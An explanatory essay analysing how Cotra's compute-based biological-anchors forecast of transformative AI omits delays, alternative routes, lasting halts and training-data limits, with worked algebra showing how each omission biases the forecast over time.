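# What compute-based forecasts of transformative AI leave out, and how each omission biases them

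## What a compute-only forecast measures

Transformative AI (TAI) means artificial intelligence with an impact on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. This definition doesn't specify what such a system would look like. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast of TAI as an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it more precisely as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of the current twenty-five or so.

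Nobody can directly measure how close the world is to transformative AI, so several forecasters have turned to something they can measure, *compute*, which is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. During training, a model attempts a task a huge number of times. After each attempt, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the next attempt goes slightly better. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, which forecasters count in FLOP, single additions or multiplications. A compute-based forecast estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford to buy that much.

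Being able to afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI) is different from having built it. A company might have the money and the chips but lack the training data, or a government might forbid the training run. Someone might also reach TAI earlier with a cheaper method that doesn't need such a large run.

### The biological anchors model

In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra traced compute-based forecasting to writers of the 1990s such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of chips, and expected human-level AI once a brain's worth of computing cost $1,000 or $10,000, which put the date between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because a computer that could run a brain-like program is no help without the program. She added the cost of searching for the program, which in current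 practice means the cost of training.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is about a *transformative model*, meaning a single trained model that would have a transformative impact if people ran many copies of it. Cotra labelled the report a work in progress, and the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warned that the numbers were still very much in flux and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

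The model compares two quantities year by year, the compute that training would require and the compute that somebody could afford. For most of her cases Cotra builds the requirement, using the algorithms of 2020, from this product:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the arithmetic the model does in one subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. She sets F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K·P^α is the number of examples the model has to learn from, roughly 10^13. The exponent α, about 0.8, comes from scaling laws, which are measured relations between the size of a neural network and the data it needs.

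H, the effective horizon length, is the least certain term. It is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, H may be about a second. For learning to do scientific research, it may be years, because the results of a choice take so long to appear. (H is different from the measure now called a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.) Multiplying the central values of the other terms gives about 10^29 × H FLOP, and Cotra's full distributions centre nearer 10^30 × H. If H can be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, the compute requirement varies a billionfold.

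Cotra therefore splits H into three ranges and adds three cruder comparisons with biology, which gives her six anchors. She weights each anchor by her probability that it is the right guide to the smallest training run that would work. The medians below come from the 2022 summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI, and the weights are Cotra's own.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
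|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised because machines learn less efficiently | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network; H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; H of years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network; H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
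| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network; H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra assigned the weights on the supposition that developers would have the data and training environments they needed, so the weights don't account for a shortage of either. She also reduced the probability of compute requirements that companies could already afford to meet in 2020. She gave no probability to requirements below about 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, at a cost of about $1 million. She reduced the probability of requirements from there up to 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model or at least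 made a lot of money from a lesser one. This adjustment removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of that in the short-horizon one. But if companies lacked data or a workable training method rather than compute, the absence of a transformative model in 2020 is weak evidence about how much compute one needs.

The requirement falls over time as algorithms improve. Researchers had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition benchmark halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, reasoning that nobody was yet working directly on reducing the compute needed for a transformative training run. She also capped the total reduction at a factor of 10 to 100,000, depending on the anchor. Later forecasters often use *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better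 algorithms.

Affordable compute is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars someone will spend. Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years and levels off after about a millionfold improvement. She assumes that spending on the largest single run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP, which she based on state megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

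In a rough calculation with her central numbers, AlphaStar's cost implies 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. Five years of falling prices raise that to 4 × 10^17, so a $1 billion training run in 2025 buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and five years of better algorithms cut it to about 7.5 × 10^33, which is still nearly twenty million times what the 2025 run buys. Cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together shrink that gap by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the run becomes affordable after about nineteen years, in the mid-2040s. The same calculation for the short-horizon anchor gives the late 2030s.

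The first year in which some actor could and would pay for the run is the *affordability date*. Cotra does not know which anchor is right, or the exact requirement under any of them, so her result is a probability for each year, the *affordability curve*:

C(Y) = sum over the anchors of (weight × probability that the requirement in year Y is no more than the compute affordable in year Y)

For the "none of these" row, Cotra assumes that nobody develops TAI this century, which she calls a "somewhat conservative assumption". The row therefore adds nothing to the sum in any year, and C(Y) cannot pass 90% before 2100.

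### What the percentages refer to

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the curve is at about 8% in 2030, 15% in 2036, 47% in 2050 and 78% in 2100. It crosses 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 46% for 2050. The curve rises more slowly after mid-century partly because spending has by then reached its ceiling, which grows only as fast as the economy.

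Readers have mostly taken these numbers as the chance of TAI itself. Epoch AI's table lists them under headings such as "P(TAI before 2030)". Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, reports that Cotra found a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, also presents the results as the chance of transformative AI in his guide for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, though he adds that the full report contains some nuance on the point.

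Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes Cotra as writing that her model is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". It estimates the probability that the necessary compute "would be attainable for some AI project" if algorithms, spending and prices follow a business-as-usual course. This condition makes the result a *conditional forecast*, one that assumes events such as a war or a government slowdown do not happen. An *all-things-considered forecast* is what a forecaster believes after adjusting a model's output for whatever the model omits.

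Most readers want the *arrival curve*, F(Y), the probability that TAI has arrived by year Y. The *bias* of a compute-only forecast in a given year is C(Y) minus F(Y), so it is positive when the forecast's probability is too high. Three things make the curves differ. *Delay* is the time between the affordability date and arrival by the compute route. A *lasting halt* is an event that stops TAI from arriving within the forecast period. Both lower F(Y) relative to C(Y). An *other route* is a way to TAI that does not need the single large training run, and it raises F(Y).

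### Why compute

Cotra relied heavily on compute because it can be counted in FLOP, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit. The price of FLOP also has a long record that a forecaster can extrapolate, and training one very large model was an extension of what leading developers were already doing in 2020.

She also thought compute was the factor most likely to hold developers back. Epoch AI's summary collects the evidence for this view. Many of the network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old, and they became competitive only when researchers could run them on far more hardware. The compute in large training runs had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms had improved 44-fold since 2012. Scaling laws also suggested that more compute would bring predictable returns. This evidence shows that compute had been a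 powerful driver of progress. It is weaker support for the claim that nothing else would limit progress later, because other shortages had little chance to show while everyone was short of compute.

One reviewer of the draft thought the focus on compute was less restrictive than it looks. Someone who believes that data is the main limit can still use the framework by raising the 2020 compute requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This works well enough for an input that accumulates steadily, but not for a ban or a war, because those obstacles don't scale with the size of the training run and a richer developer can't simply overcome them by spending more.

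Cotra told Filan that the threshold that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, for which she wrote the forecast, was whether there was a convincing case for a probability of transformative AI in the tens of percent within the next 10 to 20 years. With such a case, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and could spend it on specific bets about which institutions and methods would be involved. Its funding decisions therefore depended most on the near-term part of the forecast, which is also the part that delay affects most.

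### What the model leaves out

Cotra acknowledges most of the gaps in her report. She notes that transformative AI could arrive later than forecast because training also requires data, environments (the simulated or real settings in which a model practises) and human feedback (people's judgements of a model's output, which developers use to correct it). She expected none of these to be the bottleneck but was far from certain. Karnofsky thinks the most important missing piece may be setting up the trial-and-error process, because a model needs an enormous number of tries at the task that matters, and arranging them for something like original science could be prohibitively difficult.

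Developers may also have to make a model robust and reliable before anyone will trust it with important work, and the scaling laws may break down at sizes nobody has tried. Research could stall altogether because of regulation, a global catastrophe or an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse.

Transformative AI could arrive earlier than Cotra forecasts if there are cheaper ways to build it. Programmers might write part of the system by hand, or many specialised models might together transform the economy before any single model could. Cotra estimates the requirement for a model with roughly the human spread of abilities, but a model far better than people at some things and worse at others might cost less to train and still be transformative. She also assumes that the gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms reach a maximum and stop, but they are more likely to slow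 down and continue. Karnofsky adds that AI short of transformative could still earn enough money, or help enough with chip design, to bring the large training run forward.

The items act in different ways, which matters when adding them up. Missing data or a long testing period delays arrival, so its effect on the curve eventually shrinks. A catastrophe could prevent arrival permanently. The chance that someone has found a cheaper route can only grow with time. The assumption that progress reaches a ceiling is a separate kind of problem because it is an error in the affordability estimate itself. It would make C(Y) too low even for readers who want to know only about affordability.

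### Which way Cotra thought the errors run

She concluded that the direction of the bias depends on the date. In the very short term, such as 2025, she expected the model to overestimate the probability of TAI. Datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance could delay a project that could pay for the compute, and a few years leaves little time to build what is missing. In the long term, such as 2075, she expected the model to underestimate the probability, since researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path to TAI" by then. Both were her judgements about what felt especially likely, and she did not calculate either bias.

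Cotra also had a more general argument that the estimates should run low. If the large training run would work, then by the time someone can afford it, somebody will plausibly have developed TAI, either that way or by a cheaper method. The date when the brute-force method becomes affordable is then a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date, and C(Y) should be too low for every year. Some of her technical advisers were confident in this view. Cotra did not go that far, because many of the distortions she could identify pushed the model's probabilities up, so she treated the output as a "rough central estimate".

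Yudkowsky rejected the upper bound because it holds only if the method would work at some scale, and he suspected that larger versions of the language models of the day would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He also expected that whatever method came first would have little to do with Cotra's parameters. Karnofsky replied that something close to existing methods was a strong contender, and that affordable brute force plus decades of further invention does loosely bound the date. They disagreed about whether the big run would succeed, which better estimates of price and spending trends cannot settle. Events have since favoured Cotra on that point. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that most of her critics' challenges failed, although it finds her date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

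Cotra's corrections were small. At the median, she treated the two sides as roughly cancelling and moved 2052 to 2050, a round number that, as Epoch AI notes, also avoided implying too much precision. Her own probability for 2050 is therefore 50% against the model's 47%, so the model's bias is about minus three points. She told a reader of the draft that her 10% date for TAI was between 2031 and 2036, where the model has 2031. If so, the model's bias in 2036 is at most about five points, its 15% less her 10%. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that the report's figures had been close to her all-things-considered view, and that other ways of thinking about the question had not given her much reason to change them.

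Cotra had some reason to keep the adjustments modest. The compute requirement in her model spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and she told Filan that the uncertainty from everything outside the model, though considerable, was probably smaller than that. But this comparison is about the width of the whole distribution, and a model that puts only 8% on 2030 can be badly wrong about 2030 for reasons that barely change that width. She also conceded that her interpretation of the output combined many different considerations that a fully principled analysis would handle separately. Whether the bias changes sign, and in what decade, depends on how large each of these considerations is.

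## Why the bias could change direction over time

Cotra's claim that the bias changes direction depends on two opposing effects, delay and other routes. Simple algebra shows when one exceeds the other and how large each has to be.

### Two routes to TAI

The compute route is the one Cotra models, in which someone pays for an enormous training run and gets a transformative model. Call G(Y) the probability that this route has delivered TAI by year Y. It delivers at the affordability date plus the delay, so with a fixed delay of D years, G is the affordability curve moved D years later:

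G(Y) = C(Y − D)

If the delay is five years, the probability of arrival by 2050 is the probability that the run was affordable by 2045.

Call A(Y) the probability that some other route has delivered TAI by year Y. TAI arrives as soon as any route works, so it is still missing in year Y only if the compute route and the other routes have all failed. If the compute route and the others are independent, meaning that the success of one is no guide to the success of the other, the probability that both have failed is (1 − G)(1 − A). The arrival curve is therefore:

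F = 1 − (1 − G)(1 − A) = G + A(1 − G)

A is multiplied by 1 − G because another route changes the outcome only when the compute route has not already delivered. Subtracting F from C gives the bias:

bias = C − F = (C − G) − A(1 − G)

Ignoring delay makes the forecast too high by C − G, and ignoring other routes makes it too low by A(1 − G). The forecast is too high overall when the first error is larger and too low when the second is larger.

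Gwern's essay *Technology Forecasting*, on why experts underrate new technologies, makes a general argument for the A term. A technology needs only one path to succeed, so a forecaster who considers one path will set the probability too low. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material in parallel because each had serious obstacles and only one had to work. Five independent approaches with a 13% chance each give a 50% chance that at least one works. But this argument concerns only the A term, and a forecast that ignores many alternative paths can still be too high if the delay on the main path is long enough.

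### A worked example

The numbers for C below come from Cotra's 2020 model. The five-year delay and the values of A (2% in 2036, 15% in 2050 and 50% in 2100) are invented for illustration. G is the value of the affordability curve five years earlier, with straight lines drawn between the curve's published points.

| | 2036 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the training run is affordable | 15% | 47% | 78% |
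| G: the compute route has delivered | 10% | 36% | 75% |
| A: another route has delivered | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| F: TAI has arrived | 12% | 46% | 87.5% |
| C − G, in points | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| A(1 − G), in points | 2 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Bias, in points | +3 | +1 | −10 |

The bias starts positive, falls to about zero in the early 2050s and ends strongly negative, which is the pattern Cotra described. It reaches zero close to her median of 2052, where she judged that the distortions roughly cancelled, but this results from the chosen numbers and so does not support her judgement. Astral Codex Ten no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, so the exact years matter less than the change from positive to negative.

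A delay lowers C by roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which C is rising. C rises about 1 point a year between 2031 and 2036, 2.3 points a year between 2036 and 2050, and 0.6 points a year after 2052, so a five-year delay lowers it by about 5, 11 and 3 points in those periods. By 2095 almost everyone who will be able to afford the run this century already can, so waiting another five years makes little difference.

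As a share of the forecast probability, though, the loss is greatest at the start. The five-year delay removes more than half of the 2030 probability, a third of the 2036 probability, about a quarter of the 2050 probability and 4% of the 2100 probability. The 2030 figure falls from 8% to roughly 3%, because Cotra, reading from her spreadsheet in the 2021 interview with Filan, put the probability five years ahead at about 3%.

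For someone deciding what to fund, the proportional change in a probability can matter more than the change in percentage points. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy suspected the probability of TAI by 2036 was at least 10%, a number Karnofsky had published in 2016. The affordability curve reaches 10% in 2031, so with a five-year delay the compute route gives exactly 10% by 2036. If the delay is any longer, the compute route gives less than 10%, and other routes would have to supply the rest.

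The gain from other routes depends on A, which rises over time, and on 1 − G, which falls. In the example, 90% of cases still have no transformative AI from the compute route in 2036, but only 25% do in 2100. C is 78% in 2100 and F cannot exceed 100%, so the model can underestimate F by at most 22 percentage points that year, but could overestimate it by up to 78.

### How strong the near-term half of the claim is

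The formula also gives a minimum value of A for the forecast to be too low:

A > (C − G) / (1 − G)

With a five-year delay, this threshold is about 6% in 2036, 17% in 2050 and 12% in 2100. Someone who gave another route a 10% chance of working by 2036 would put F at 19%, four points above the model's 15%, and would reject Cotra's near-term claim. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky gives a reason to keep A small at that date. He thinks a completely different paradigm could emerge, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, but sees no particular reason to expect one within 15 years.

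The near-term claim also depends on how long the delay is. With A at 2% in 2036, other routes add just under 2 points and each year of delay removes about 1 point, so the model overestimates only if the delay is longer than about two years. Developers can collect data and build tests while they wait for compute to become cheaper. If they finish before they can afford the compute, the delay could be close to zero and the overestimate would disappear.

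Using a single delay for every case is a simplification. In general, G is the average of C(Y − D) over the possible delays, weighted by their probabilities. On a straight stretch of the curve only the average delay matters, so an even chance of no delay or a ten-year delay gives the same G as a certain five-year delay. The formula fails if delays are longest where training needs the most compute.

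Filan raised one way this could happen, asking whether the training run itself might take decades once somebody could pay for it. Cotra replied that much of the work can happen in parallel. If training needs 100 million examples, developers often do best to process 100,000 at a time and update the model 1,000 times in sequence. She thought the lag might well be short for the anchors most like existing training runs, but she was unsure about the evolution anchor and the upper part of the long-horizon range.

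The bias could change direction because of the effective horizon length H, the experience needed to judge whether a change helped. Suppose each of the 1,000 updates has to wait for one complete attempt at the task. At human speed, 17-minute attempts would take 12 days in total, and 12-day attempts would take about 32 years. A model working a hundred times faster than a person would cut the 32 years to four months, but it would still need more than three centuries if each attempt took a person 32 years. Cotra said this consideration might stretch the late end of her distribution, and that she had not examined it in depth because she cared most about the early end. Long horizons would lower G mainly at late dates, which weakens the long-term half of her claim.

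### Temporary stops and lasting halts

The delay considered so far affects only the compute route. A world war or a worldwide ban could stop other routes as well. Suppose all AI work is certain to stop for 15 years near the start of the period and then resume where it left off. The whole arrival curve moves 15 years later. F in 2050 falls from 46% to about 10%, which makes the compute-only model 37 points too high. F in 2100 falls only from 87.5% to about 80%, so the model's 78% is still slightly too low.

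The same reasoning appears in a much more sceptical forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates the probability of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a more demanding target than Cotra's. It multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, and gets 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100. Five of the ten are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, by a slowdown that AI systems themselves prompt, by war, by pandemic and by depression. The combined chance of avoiding all five is 38% by 2043 and 72% by 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that a war, pandemic or depression could stop the work for decades and still leave time to finish by 2100, so only a lasting inability to build the technology, or a lasting lack of interest in it, matters on that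 timescale.

A lasting halt needs separate treatment because it does not wear off. If h is the probability that such a halt begins before TAI would otherwise have arrived, then:

F = (1 − h) × [G + A(1 − G)]

In the worked example, the model's estimate for 2100 is 10 points too low. An h of about 11% lowers F from 87.5% to 78%, which removes the underestimate. A larger h makes the model's estimate too high at every date. By a rough calculation, a lasting halt with a one-in-300 chance of beginning in any given year after 2020 would produce an h of about 11%, because in the example's successful cases TAI arrives on average in the mid-2050s.

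Cotra's long-term claim therefore depends on most halts being temporary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 72% implies an h of 28%, well above the threshold. In the example, this puts F at 63% in 2100 and makes the model 15 points too high. But the result depends heavily on how much the five dangers overlap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who think several steps are correlated should keep only the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Here, the least likely step is avoiding regulation or avoiding war, with a 90% chance by 2100. That makes h 10% and F about 79%, so the bias in 2100 is close to zero.

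Allyn-Feuer and Sanders condition each of their probabilities on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is correct if they judged the conditions well. They illustrate how hard that is with a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by imagining six stages with a 50% chance of survival at each. A candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than 50% chance at the sixth. Similarly, an AI industry that has come through a war and heavy regulation is probably harder for a depression to stop.

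Karnofsky's own probabilities also conflict with the long-term claim. He gives at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. Cotra's curve gives about 55% by 2060, so by his estimates the model is too high by at most 5 points in 2036, about 5 in 2060 and 11 in 2100. In the worked example, an h of 24% would produce his two-thirds, but lasting halts do not seem to be why his probabilities are lower. He writes that he would normally translate his feeling about 2060 into a probability of 60% to 65%, but lowered it to 50% because claims about TAI carry a burden of proof. Without that adjustment, he would think the model 5 to 10 points too low in 2060.

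He also gives the best argument for treating most obstacles as delays. By 2060 researchers will have had 40 years to find better algorithms and collect data from AI products already in use. If something other than compute becomes the limit, there will be strong incentives and plenty of time to remove it. This argument is convincing for shortages that money and effort can fix, but less so for a political decision to stop, because the incentives that help developers solve a data shortage could also lead a government to conclude that the technology is dangerous.

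The bias depends as much on whether an event stops every route or only one as on whether the event lasts. The table below gives the bias in points if each of three events has a one-in-five chance of happening early in the period. Everything else is as in the worked example.

| Event with a one-in-five chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such event | +3 | +1 | −10 |
| All AI work stops for 15 years, then resumes | +6 | +9 | −8 |
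| The compute route never works, but other routes still can | +5 | +8 | −2 |
| No route works this century | +6 | +11 | +8 |

These cases would be hard to tell apart in 2036 because they diverge only later in the century. Evidence that AI is behind schedule in the first decade or two of a compute-based forecast is therefore little help in choosing a long-term correction. A failure of scaling laws, which would damage the compute route in particular, lowers the 2100 forecast by 8 points, whereas a permanent ban on all routes lowers it by 18.

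### What brings arrival forward

Other routes bring arrival forward by raising A, but several omitted factors do so by making the affordability date earlier. One is the money that AI could earn before it becomes transformative, which is why Karnofsky thinks the model slightly understates the case for TAI by 2036.

Each year of such a speed-up cancels one year of delay. If those earnings bring affordability forward by three years and the other obstacles still take five, the net delay is two years. Then G in 2036 is 13% instead of 10%, F is just under 15%, and the near-term overestimate disappears. By 2050 the model's forecast is about 4 percentage points too low.

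Cotra told Filan that raising the amount someone would spend immediately from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Making spending double every year instead of every two and a half years raised the probability by 2036 only from 20% to 25%. (Her spreadsheet evidently gave a higher starting number for 2036 that day than the 15% on the published curve.) A one-off jump in budgets therefore raises the probability most in the earliest years, when delay also reduces it by the largest proportion.

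Cotra told Filan that all her limits on progress in chips and algorithms take hold after about 2060. She said that loosening them would make the curve climb more steadily after that and reach a higher level by 2100, with little change before 2050. A delay also lowers a curve more if the curve is still climbing in the 2090s, so correcting limits that are too tight would raise C(2100) and widen the gap between C and G.

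How much other routes can add also depends on the starting curve. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the range Cotra considered plausible runs from a conservative case, with a median of 2090 and a probability of 60% by 2100, to an aggressive case, with a median of 2040 and a probability of 90% by 2100. With the same five-year delay and A still at 50% in 2100, the model is about 17 points too low in the conservative case and 3 points too low in the aggressive one. A lasting-halt probability of 23% would remove the underestimate in the conservative case, but only 4% would be needed in the aggressive case. People who already expect affordable compute soon therefore have the least reason to think a compute-only forecast is too low in the long run, unless they also think other routes are likelier than the example assumes.

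### When the routes succeed or fail together

The formula for F assumes that the compute route and the other routes are independent. They probably are not, because they share researchers, chips, funding and laws. To drop the assumption, replace A with A′, the probability that another route has delivered *given that the compute route has not*:

F = G + A′(1 − G)

If the routes tend to fail together, A′ is lower than A, and the long-term underestimate shrinks. In the worked example, it disappears when A′ in 2100 falls to 12%, even though A stays at 50%.

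The bias can fall to zero without an extreme case. Suppose TAI is so hard in one world in five that no route works this century. In the other four-fifths, the routes succeed independently, and the overall numbers for 2100 stay at G = 75% and A = 50%. The compute route must then succeed in about 94% of those worlds and another route in about 63%. This makes F 78%, the same as the model's number, so the bias is zero. The other routes mostly succeed in worlds where the compute route also succeeds. At the extreme, where other routes never succeed unless the compute route does, F is 75% and the model is 3 points too high.

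Part of this overlap comes from the 10% weight that Cotra gave to "none of these" anchors. In the example, the compute route has not produced transformative AI by 2100 in 25% of cases, and this weight accounts for 10 of those 25 points. If other routes also fail in those worlds but keep their 50% chance everywhere else, F is 82.5% and the underestimate shrinks from about 10 points to about 5. The written report fixes this allowance at 10%, but in the interview with Filan, Cotra said she let it shrink from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100 to try to model breakthroughs. A curve built that way already includes some of what A is meant to capture, so adding all of A would count some breakthroughs twice.

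There are good reasons to expect the routes to fail together. Epoch AI points out that old algorithms became competitive only when researchers had more compute, which suggests that a world short of compute would also be slow to discover methods that need less of it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that any transformative system built by 2043 will almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips made in expensive factories, so a war that destroyed those factories would set back nearly every route. Karnofsky allows that some tasks may not be learnable even with a lot of trial and error, which would hurt most methods that rely on training.

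There is also a reason to expect the opposite. If large training runs stopped producing progress, their funding and researchers would probably move to other approaches. Gwern compares two ways of producing highly optimised human genomes. One is repeated selection among embryos, which depends on a difficult stem-cell step that probably has no good substitute. The other is synthesising the genome directly, which has many competing methods, so researchers can switch if one fails. If AI resembles genome synthesis, a stalled compute route would make other routes more likely to succeed, and A′ would be higher than A. In the most favourable case, where other routes succeed whenever the compute route fails, F in 2100 is 100% and the model's estimate is 22 points too low.

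The balance between these reasons probably changes with time. Over ten years, researchers cannot easily replace a ruined chip industry or build a new field, so the routes should mostly fail together. Over eighty years, they have time to move to another method, which supports Cotra's view that the model's long-term probabilities are too low. But extra time helps much less if the compute route fails because the problem is far harder than anyone expected, since the same difficulty would affect the other routes.

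## Training data

Karnofsky expects time and money to remove most obstacles, and his argument fits training data well. Developers can search for more data, buy it, generate it with other models, or find algorithms that need less of it. In the meantime, how much a data shortage should lower the probabilities in a compute-only forecast depends on whether these methods keep pace with the growth of training runs.

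### How data enters the 2020 model

In Cotra's formula, data matters only because training on more examples takes more compute. Her median model has to learn from about 10 trillion examples. The number of examples rises with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters would need about 6.3 times as many examples. Each example would also take ten times the compute, so training would take about 63 times the compute.

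In Cotra's model, the examples themselves cost almost nothing. For a language model, an example is roughly one *token*, a short chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and in 2020 developers could copy trillions of them from the internet. The assumption fails for text that somebody has to write. At one cent a word, 10 trillion new tokens would cost about $75 billion, compared with the $1 billion she assumed for the largest training run of 2025.

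### The Chinchilla result

Cotra took her exponent of 0.8 largely from scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. According to those laws, a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model and relatively little to train on more data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They concluded that parameters and tokens should instead grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To check, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was trained with a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and learned from only 300 billion tokens.

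Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So compute = 6 × parameters × tokens. Putting in one parameter for every 20 tokens gives compute = 0.3 × tokens², and therefore:

tokens = √(compute / 0.3)

At the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the need for data grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. Developers often depart from this ratio because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, both when serving customers and during further training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that leading models are up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run needs ten times as many tokens as it would at the 20-to-1 ratio with the same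 compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 2,000 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 577 trillion |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion | 1.8 quadrillion |
| 10^29 | 577 trillion | 5.8 quadrillion |

Chinchilla affects Cotra's forecast in two opposite ways. If a transformative model needs 3 × 10^14 parameters, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter raises its data requirement from 10 trillion tokens to 6 quadrillion, 600 times as many. But Cotra based that size on the human brain, which may be larger than a machine needs to be. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have put extra computation into bigger brains instead. If enough text exists, a developer could use 10^29 FLOP to train a model a tenth the size of Cotra's, which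 would lower the compute requirement and bring forward the date when training becomes affordable. However, a larger model learns more from each new example, which may matter for work that nobody has written down.

### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, published in 2022 and revised in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much text is available for training. In 2022 they expected developers to exhaust high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, by about 2026. The revision estimated a larger usable supply, because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work as well as curated collections and that models benefit from training on the same text several times. It put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends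 at the time continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

By the Chinchilla formula, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Compute scales with the square of the data, so the tenfold range for the stock of tokens becomes a hundredfold range for the run, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, also from 2024, examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays inside data centres would stop training runs from growing. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That run calls for about 800 trillion tokens, nearly three times the central estimate for text, so the conclusion depends on other kinds of data. With images, audio and video included, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to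 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for runs of roughly 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a more than 3,000-fold range.

### How the projections have held up

The median date for running out of text is still two years away, and developers haven't disclosed enough to show whether they are on course to do so by then. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* reports that the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, released in 2024, on 18 trillion tokens. To use the whole stock by 2028, a developer would have to train on about 17 times as many. Alibaba used 250 tokens for each of the model's 72 billion parameters, and about three and a half times as much text as the Chinchilla formula recommends for that amount of compute.

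Compute has also grown less than the projections assumed. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post). At 20 tokens per parameter, a run below 10^26 FLOP needs at most 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the stock. At 2,000 per parameter, it could need up to 183 trillion, over half the stock. Anthropic has not published its ratio, so the disclosure is not enough to tell whether it has years of text left or has nearly run out.

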